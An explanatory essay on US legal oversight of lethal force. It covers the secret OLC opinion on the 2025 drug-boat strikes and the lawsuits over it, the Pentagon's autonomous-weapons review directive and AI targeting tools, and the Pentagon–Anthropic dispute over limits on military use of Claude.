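The most reliable account of the process comes from a lawsuit. The ACLU and another advocacy group, the Center for Constitutional Rights, sued for the opinion in December 2025. The government had to justify withholding it, which Ryan Watzel, a career OLC lawyer, did under oath in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026). The lawyers in the White House Counsel's Office who advise the NSC had asked for the opinion. It is dated September 5, three days after the first strike, and signed by a deputy assistant attorney general whom Watzel does not name. Several weeks earlier, OLC had given its advice at a meeting with senior lawyers from the White House Counsel's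 Office, the NSC and three other agencies.

*Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026) quotes a fuller list of participants from Charles Young's Senate testimony: the CIA, the State Department, the Justice Department, the White House counsel, the Pentagon's general counsel and judge advocates. In Young's account, OLC wrote down the group's consensus, whereas in Watzel's it supplied the answer.

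In *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government's trial lawyers, Clayton and Aronoff (2026), concede that OLC finished its written opinion after President Trump had decided to use force, but say the advice came before his decision. Late opinions are not unusual. OLC published its reasoning on the April 2018 airstrikes in Syria at the end of May that year, and Krass signed the Libya opinion after the bombing had begun.

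But Trump may have made up his mind before the lawyers met. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he had secretly signed a directive to use military force against drug cartels, and the plaintiffs say he signed it in July. The government admits it has a document matching their request but won't describe its contents, and says it is speculation that the document authorized the strikes. If the directive only asked for options, the lawyers' advice could still have influenced the decision; otherwise, they were looking for a legal way to carry out what he had already decided.

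Watzel also wrote, in a sworn statement, that the advice concerned the "legal availability" of military action, which is close to the anonymous official's phrase "a legally available option". Watzel did not say that OLC had applied the stricter best-view standard. The wording does not prove that OLC abandoned that standard, since a lawyer can sincerely conclude that the best reading of the law makes an option available.

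### The lawyers who objected

In November 2025 NBC News reported that Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, had objected to the strikes in August because he was concerned that they could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose participants to legal risk. More senior officials, including some at OLC, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns with lawyers in the chain of command.

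Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, announced in October that he would retire, less than a year into a post that usually lasts about three years. News organizations reported that he too had questioned the strikes, but he did not publicly give that as his reason for retiring. The White House had already dismissed Ney, who also reportedly had doubts, in May.

Overruling a lawyer does not by itself mean that review failed. OLC exists partly to settle disagreements among lawyers, and Meagher could have been wrong. But no public account describes any change that followed from his objection, such as a stricter standard of evidence or a rule that the Coast Guard should first try to stop the boat and arrest the crew, as it had done for decades.

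Objecting became harder once OLC had written its opinion. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, read it in early November and described its likely effect on officers. He said an opinion that calls the strikes a legitimate option, promises protection from prosecution and follows a unanimous meeting of lawyers "feels sufficient to tick the box". An officer who still had doubts could take them up the chain of command, but would soon reach the people behind the opinion.

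The opinion drew particular criticism for its promise, reported by The Washington Post, that personnel who took part in the strikes would not face future prosecution. According to Courthouse News, the Justice Department's public position is that the orders were lawful and nobody can be prosecuted for following them. Barron's opinion on al-Awlaki had used similar logic. An OLC opinion does not bind a court, but a later administration would find it hard to prosecute people who had relied on one. In 2009 the Obama administration declined to prosecute interrogators who had followed the post-2001 opinions in good faith.

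The lawyer who signed the boat-strike opinion may have less protection. The Washington Examiner reported that former ethics officials asked the Justice Department in December 2025 to investigate the opinion.

### The administration's legal case

The argument under American law relies on the national-interest test that OLC has used for presidents of both parties and later applied to the Maduro operation. Brief air strikes with no troops on the ground fall short of war at least as clearly as the seven months of bombing in Libya did.

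T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told members of Congress in the autumn of 2025 that the sixty-day limit in the War Powers Resolution did not apply to the boat strikes. He argued, as Koh had over Libya, that the strikes were not "hostilities", because the crews could not realistically endanger American forces. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end the strikes.

The administration told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, which under international law means a war between a state and an organized armed group. The two main requirements are that the violence is too intense for ordinary policing and that the group is organized well enough to fight, with something like a military hierarchy. Some cartels have heavy weapons, control territory and battle Latin American armies. Drugs kill tens of thousands of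 Americans a year, and the New York Times reported that the opinion accepts White House claims that the cartels intend this harm.

If a war exists, the military may attack enemy fighters without showing that each one poses an imminent threat, and it may destroy military objectives. The United States has long counted goods whose sale pays for the enemy's fighting as military objectives. It bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks and the Taliban's drug laboratories on that theory. The administration reportedly extends the theory to the cocaine on the boats, so that the cargo is the target and the crew's deaths are a consequence of attacking it. The administration also reportedly invokes the right to help other countries in the region defend themselves against the cartels.

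Each part of this case has some precedent, so it is stronger than critics usually allow. But the international argument depends on whether there is actually a war with the cartels.

### What specialists reply

Most specialists in the law of armed conflict who have written about the strikes think the US is not at war with the cartels. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the field, and colleagues argued in Just Security in December 2025 that the crews, the drugs and the boats are all unlawful targets. Drug trafficking is a crime, and selling a dangerous product is not an armed attack, even if many buyers die. Only fighting between the parties counts towards an armed conflict, and the cartels and the US military were not fighting each other before September 2025.

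Even a real conflict with one cartel would not make everybody who carries its cargo a fighter. The Pentagon's own law of war manual forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and a crew hired to move cocaine ordinarily does not. The argument for attacking the cargo also has weaknesses. Many US allies reject the theory that a military may attack whatever pays for a war, and the oil and opium attacked in Syria and Afghanistan paid for a war that was already under way. Geoffrey Corn, formerly the Army's senior adviser on the law of war, told the New York Times that the administration was not stretching the legal envelope but "shredding it".

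Without a war, peacetime law applies. It allows officials to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, which is why the critics call the strikes extrajudicial killings.

Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocked another weakness. The administration says the crews are too harmless for the strikes to count as hostilities, but also that the violence is grave enough to count as a war. A defender could answer that the War Powers Resolution concerns risk to American troops, while the international test concerns the conflict as a whole. That makes the two claims formally compatible, but it lets the president kill the enemy in a war with no deadline for seeking Congress's approval.

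Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who read the opinion, said that it misquoted documents from the period when the Constitution was written. Another senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican who also read it, called the strikes "completely authorized". The criticisms are hard to check while the text is secret.

The specialists have the stronger argument about whether a war exists. OLC's contrary view depended heavily on facts from its client. Watzel describes a statement of facts attached to the opinion and says that NSC staff or other executive branch offices supplied the factual material. Barron also relied on his clients for facts, but those facts concerned one man's activities. For the boat strikes, the White House's description of the cartels determined whether the law of war applied at all.

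### The second strike on September 2

The first strike on September 2 killed nine of the 11 people on the boat. The other two clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes until a second strike killed them, according to the ACLU (2026). The Washington Post revealed this on November 28, 2025, and reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board.

Hegseth denied it. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in command, had acted within his authority and the law of armed conflict when he ordered the second strike. Bradley told members of Congress in December that he had received no order to kill everyone. His defenders argued that the survivors were still part of the fight because cocaine remained in the wreck and they might have recovered it with help from other traffickers.

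Killing the survivors is the hardest part of the campaign to defend, because the objection applies whether or not a war exists. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Pentagon's manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of OLC, thought an argument for the strikes in general was conceivable, though unconvincing. Outside the Beltway's *Hegseth Ordered ‘No Quarter’ for Drug Boats* quotes him as writing that there could be "no conceivable legal justification" for killing the survivors.

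The opinion includes advice on how the government should carry out the strikes, but OLC did not finish it until three days after the survivors died. The lawyers may have given the same advice at the earlier meeting. Nobody outside the government knows whether they discussed survivors, or whether Bradley received any such advice.

The military treated survivors differently the next month. After a strike on October 16, the Navy rescued two men from a semi-submersible vessel, and the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. If they had been detained, they could have asked a federal judge to decide whether the country was at war with the cartels. The administration has not said this is why it sent them home, but the decision fits Hathaway's observation that courts matter most in detention cases.

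### Who has read the opinion

In late October 2025 the administration showed the opinion to a group of Republican senators, and Democrats protested at being left out. The White House press secretary said on December 1 that all 100 senators, all 435 representatives and the lawyers of the relevant committees could read it, but only in a secure facility. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, defended the administration's openness in July 2026. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said in a letter to the court that Blanche meant the head of OLC had met committee members to discuss the legal basis.

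Far fewer people inside the government seem to have seen the opinion. Clayton and Aronoff's later brief, *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Government's Motion* (2026), states that the executive branch keeps only four paper copies. The Pentagon has one, in a safe in its general counsel's office, and only a few senior officials and their lawyers have read it. Yet General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in April 2026 that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion". Most commanders must be following orders that summarize its conclusions. A judge advocate advising on a strike may therefore know the criteria for choosing targets without knowing the argument behind them.

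In November 2025, thirteen senators asked for the opinion's release in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2025), but the main pressure has come from the lawsuit. The government claimed privilege for internal deliberations, for a lawyer's advice to a client, and for confidential communications with the president. It argued that the opinion was "just one input" into Trump's decision. The plaintiffs answered that the Pentagon had adopted the opinion as its "working law", the rules it follows in practice, and that an agency cannot keep such rules secret. They relied partly on the Second Circuit's al-Awlaki ruling.

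On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer largely agreed with the plaintiffs. Klasfeld's *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (2026) reports that he rejected the first two privileges and gave the government two weeks to give him the opinion to read privately. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) quotes his finding that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes".

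Engelmayer left the presidential privilege open because he wanted to know how widely the opinion, which the public still cannot read, had circulated. At a hearing in June, the government had argued that this privilege covered the whole document. "Wouldn't that be true of any OLC memo?" he asked, according to Common Dreams. The government sought reconsideration. Ramirez (2026) reported in *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification* that on October 27 the judge ordered the government to tell him confidentially who had read the opinion, when and why. The government filed a second declaration from Watzel on November 10. The judge issued an order about it a week later, and the government replied on November 18, according to the docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

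A victory for the plaintiffs would make the legal reasoning public, but it would not settle whether that reasoning is correct. Other lawsuits come closer to testing it. The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians who died in a strike on October 14, 2025, have sued the United States. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says that the men had been fishing and doing farm work in Venezuela and were on their way home. The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) reports that the crew of an Ecuadorian fishing boat sued in November 2026 over an airstrike that injured at least two people and destroyed their vessel. The doctrines that ended the al-Awlaki cases could also end these lawsuits.

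### The military's lawyers

In February 2025, six months before the first strike, Hegseth announced he was replacing the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Navy's top judge advocate had recently retired, and an acting officer held the post. Hegseth told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks". He also complained that judge advocates had traditionally picked their own leaders, which produced a "small group of insulated officers who perpetuate the status quo".

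Hegseth did not publicly identify any bad advice from the dismissed officers, though a defense secretary may reasonably want new leadership, and commanders have long complained about overcautious lawyers. The 2004 rule against interfering with a judge advocate's advice offered the officers little protection, because it does not guarantee anyone's job.

The dismissals came before the boat strikes began, so they cannot have been punishment for objecting to the strikes. They may have discouraged later objections, since every judge advocate knew that the top ones had been dismissed. That effect is hard to measure, and Meagher reportedly objected anyway.

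The Pentagon then lent lawyers to other departments. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Hegseth had approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges to reduce the backlog in the immigration courts. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the ACLU of Massachusetts asks a court to order the release of two memos of August 27, 2025, one on identifying lawyers for transfer and the other on supporting immigration courts. No public evidence shows that the transfers took lawyers away from reviewing strikes, but the transfers left fewer lawyers for the military's other legal work.

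### Inspectors general and civil liberties offices

The administration also weakened offices that investigate after the fact. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. The White House cited "changing priorities", and Trump called such dismissals common. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

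Hegseth announced further changes at the Pentagon that month, promising to restrict anonymous complaints to the inspector general and speed up investigations. He said people had "weaponized" the complaint process against commanders. Faster investigations would help officers facing baseless accusations, but restricting anonymity makes it riskier for a junior lawyer to report a superior.

In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that examines counterterrorism programs. That left one member, too few to open new investigations. The administration argued in court that the president may remove board members at will. In March, the Department of Homeland Security moved to close its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices, which handled complaints about immigration and detention. A spokesperson said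 the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement by adding "bureaucratic hurdles". After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would keep performing the functions the law required.

Neither the board nor the Homeland Security offices had any part in approving the boat strikes, and their loss matters more for surveillance and detention. Inspectors general still examine the campaign. The Pentagon and State Department inspectors general issued a joint report on it to Congress in May 2026, when the strikes had been going on for more than eight months.

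## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon's own review rule

The lawyers in the boat-strike case judged a campaign, but the Pentagon also has its lawyers judge weapons, often years before anyone knows where the military will use them. Since 2012, it has also required three senior officials to review most weapons that can choose their own targets. This second review resembles the approval process Deeks wants for high-risk AI, but it involves only one department.

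The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for the senior review. The 2023 text may no longer be in force, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September 2026.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

The international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty lets each state choose its own review procedure and does not require it to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed the legality of new weapons under its own rules since 1974.

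Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, a reviewer asks three main questions:

- Does a specific rule ban this type of weapon, as one does with poison?
- Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose?
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, so that troops could not direct it at a military target?

If the weapon passes, the reviewer considers whether the law restricts how troops may use it and whether they will need special training or rules of engagement.

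These questions concern the weapon's normal, intended use. A lawful weapon can still kill civilians unlawfully if someone fires it at the wrong house, so a judge advocate advising on a strike has to consider the law again.

The hardest question in reviewing an AI weapon is whether it is indiscriminate. A lawyer can read the test results for an artillery shell and expect the next shell to behave the same way. Software that learned to recognize tanks in the desert may do worse in a town, and an update can change how it behaves. The lawyer's answer therefore holds only for the software version and surroundings that the engineers tested.

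Software alone can count as a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Tools to Get Legal Review, Air Force Says* describes a 2011 Air Force instruction that required a legal review of cyber capabilities, even in the most secret programs. The instruction covered software meant to disrupt, damage or destroy an adversary's systems or data, but not software that only gives access to a system to collect information. Because this test depends on what the software does to the adversary, a program that only advises its own side would not count as a weapon.

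### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 adds its own requirements to the legal review. Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, and *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023) calls the 2023 text its first major update.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It also does not require a human to be "in the loop", as Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had made the same point about the 2012 version. Officials and experts nevertheless often cite such a rule.

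Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank possible targets, time its shot and steer itself. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model, is too general to count.

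Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Nor do these autonomous ones:

- weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

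The directive excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The cyber exclusion matters because Deeks's example of machines starting a conflict by accident involves autonomous cyber tools. These tools still go through the Pentagon's ordinary legal review of cyber operations, but the three senior officials do not have to approve them.

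### What the officials must check

Two officials take part at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering joins them. Before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment does. All three must approve. They have to verify the following:

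| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate" judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits and controls | The weapon keeps to the time and area its operators intend, or else stops or asks for input | Operators get clear feedback and know how to switch functions on and off |
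| Failures | The design minimizes failures and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards work, and there is monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | The use of AI will be consistent with those principles |
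| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The Lawyers Group had no list like this. The timing is also better than in the boat-strike case, where OLC finished its written opinion after the first attack. The Pentagon's rule requires a lawyer to examine the weapon before formal development, when changing it is still relatively cheap. That is probably later than Deeks would like. Outside the largest programs, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and by then engineers may have made many of the choices that worry her.

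Lawyers contribute to the decision but have no vote. The military service or agency that wants the weapon is responsible for the legal review and coordinates it with the Pentagon's general counsel. The general counsel and the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs also have representatives on a working group that supports the three officials. The State and Justice Departments have no part in the process, so an objection like the one State raised about hacking servers in third countries would have to come from the Pentagon's own policy staff.

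The process also relies on the service to recognize that its weapon needs senior approval. The working group advises on this if the service asks, and Pentagon rules are supposed to require the service to document any claim that a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who decides when a review is necessary.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Developers who retrain an AI model every few months will have to decide each time whether the changes are substantial, and they have an interest in deciding that they aren't.

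The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four officials who take part in the review requests a waiver. The waiver does not cover the legal review, which a separate provision requires the service to carry out. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Deputy Secretary to tell Congress about it.

### A review with no known cases

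Apparently, no weapon had to undergo the senior review in at least its first seven years. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, in 2019 that none had yet been required to, and Human Rights Watch cites a similar finding by the Congressional Research Service. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. Developers may also have kept their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid the process, in which case the directive influenced their designs without producing a single decision, much as agency lawyers may have stopped plans that Brennan never saw. The rule may therefore have restrained developers, or senior officials may have set it aside whenever it applied.

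### What "appropriate" means

The directive's central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel objects that the directive gives no guidance on what the word means or who defines it. Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that the directive fails to address who would answer for damage that violates the laws of war.

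The United States explained the wording in a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in August 2018. It argued that no single level of human judgment suits every case, because weapons, battlefields and the functions within one weapon differ. It also distinguished judgment from manual control. In its view, a commander exercises judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, even if nobody approves each target.

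This flexibility has a good practical justification. A ship might sink if its defenses had to wait for a sailor to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, but the same delay could save lives with a weapon used to target people in a city. A fixed rule strict enough for the city would disable the ship's defenses.

Patel is right that the text contains no definition, but her question about who decides has a partial answer. For weapons that need senior approval, the three officials decide, since they must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. They also apply more specific tests, such as the limits on time and area. For other weapons, the decision is largely up to the service that develops them.

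The stronger objection is that the decisions are secret. Vague legal words such as "reasonable" acquire meaning through published cases that anyone can read and criticize, but the directive does not require officials to publish what they approve or why. The meaning of "appropriate" could weaken slightly with each approval without anyone outside the Pentagon noticing, which is the kind of drift Hathaway feared in the Lawyers Group's secret precedents. Publishing unclassified summaries of the decisions would answer much of Patel's objection and keep the standard flexible.

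Her point about accountability is harder to answer. The directive requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the Pentagon's AI principles hold its personnel responsible for the AI they use. Neither explains how to divide blame among the commander who launched a weapon, the officials who approved it and the engineers who trained it.

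### Software that proposes targets

Many AI tools that affect who gets killed do not fire weapons. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes one such tool, Maven, which the Pentagon established in 2017. Maven does the kind of image scanning that Deeks describes for drone footage and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

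The directive treats such software differently depending on whether it is part of a weapon, even if it does the same work either way. A weapon that contains the software counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. The weapon then needs testing, a legal review and controls that operators can understand, but not senior approval. If the software runs separately and sends suggestions to a headquarters, the Pentagon can treat it as something other than a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply.

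This distinction depends heavily on the person who selects the target. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time for that choice and requires no evidence beyond what the software provides. If operators routinely defer to the software, the software has in effect selected the target, even though a person approved it. In Kabul in 2021, one mistaken belief about a car misled a whole team for hours. A suggestion that software presents with high confidence could be at least as hard to question.

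Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI was taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which left people less time to intervene.

The hearing followed Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which Navy ships were firing Tomahawk missiles by February 28, 2026. During the campaign, a deadly strike hit a school in Minab. Military Times reported in March that the strike had raised concerns about the Pentagon's push to use AI in targeting.

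The strike on the school is a fact, but any claim that AI helped choose the target needs its own evidence. Showing that the military used Maven or a similar tool somewhere in the campaign would not be enough. An investigator would need to know whether this target first came from a person or a program, how old the intelligence was, and what anyone checked before the launch. If the target came from software, the case for reviewing such software as strictly as a weapon becomes much stronger, but if analysts chose it from an outdated file, a review of AI tools would not have prevented the deaths.

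CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would mean changing the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, along with doctrine and training. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) also calls the disagreement over definitions a serious problem, but argues for a more limited update.

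A broader definition would require more reviews. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to GAO, and three senior officials could not examine every program that sorts images. They would need a threshold, such as whether the software's suggestions can go onto a list of people or places to attack. It may also be unclear when a review should take place. Patel notes that rules for notifying Congress are written for separate, identifiable actions, while AI that supports commanders may be running all the time. Approval poses the same problem, because a program in constant use may change gradually without ever becoming a new weapon.

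### Whether projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines

Software outside the directive still comes under the Pentagon's general guidelines on "Responsible AI". These began in February 2020 with five ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

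To examine how well this was going, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically, tools that process surveillance and tools that support tactical decisions. Some involved agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision.

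NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the six tenets.
- Six of the ten reported that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four answered that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
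- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The six reports of risk are partly good news, because teams are supposed to find risks before they deploy a system. The missing requirements are more worrying, because a contractor builds what the requirements specify, and its engineers may never see a tenet that was left out. But some projects were at an early stage, and their teams may still add the missing requirements.

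Ten selected projects cannot show how common these problems are across all 378. The answers came from officials working on the projects, who had little reason to exaggerate the gaps, so the problems in these ten could be worse than reported but are unlikely to be much milder.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, though the department had signaled that its staff should apply them. They matter more for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan. If any of the four projects without matching requirements is a weapon, its developers may also have trouble meeting the directive.

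The office that promotes the guidelines had only three of its ten authorized positions filled in February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped solve.

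The directive makes the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for monitoring AI in autonomous weapons and advising the Secretary about it. The chief AI officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the post to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve such weapons for development. As a result, a chief AI officer who has doubts about a weapon may now have to raise them with a boss who wants to build it.

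GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by October 22. Hegseth has been openly impatient with this kind of process. In a January 2026 speech, he called long staffing and committee cycles "unacceptable" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His AI strategy that month expanded "Responsible AI" to include using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

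### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, ordered Hegseth to revise the directive within 90 days, by September 3. It also required a review of the directive every year after that, because AI is changing so quickly. It is not clear whether Hegseth has issued the new version or what it changes.

The order left Hegseth wide discretion over the update. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster adoption but also for AI that is reliable, controllable and tested. The order does not mention senior approval, legal reviews or human judgment, so Hegseth could keep, weaken or remove those parts of the directive. Because they are department policy, he can change them without Congress.

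Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced a revision and that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum as a whole. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Maven, considered 90 days a tight deadline. An annual review could be useful for a technology that developers update so often, but it also gives every secretary an opportunity to loosen the rules.

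The memorandum addresses Patel's question about accountability. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations observe that it places responsibility for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That at least identifies who must answer for a bad strike, but a commander may have had no part in choosing the software and no way to tell why it suggested a particular building as a target.

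Congress could make some of these protections harder to remove. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill in June 2026 to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval in July. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive alone but not a statute, and the Deputy Secretary could waive a statute's requirements only if Congress allowed it.

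## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides what is lawful

Unlike a Pentagon directive, a contract needs the supplier's agreement. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for anything the law allows. The dispute tested whether a private company can limit the government's use of frontier AI when the government's lawyers see no legal obstacle.

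### How the dispute unfolded

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed many uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited the two uses at issue. The Pentagon still gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

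That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put the clause in all its contracts for AI services.

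Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

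Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The internal review came after the announcement. The statute Hegseth cited requires a secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and notify Congress before excluding a supplier. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, the first business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Lin found no record that the Pentagon had considered milder measures. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that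 the two sides were "very close here" on the contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, Northern California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first statute |
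| April 8 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the second statute |
| August 27 | Federal district court, Northern California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and made the block permanent |
| September 25 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by 2 to 1 |

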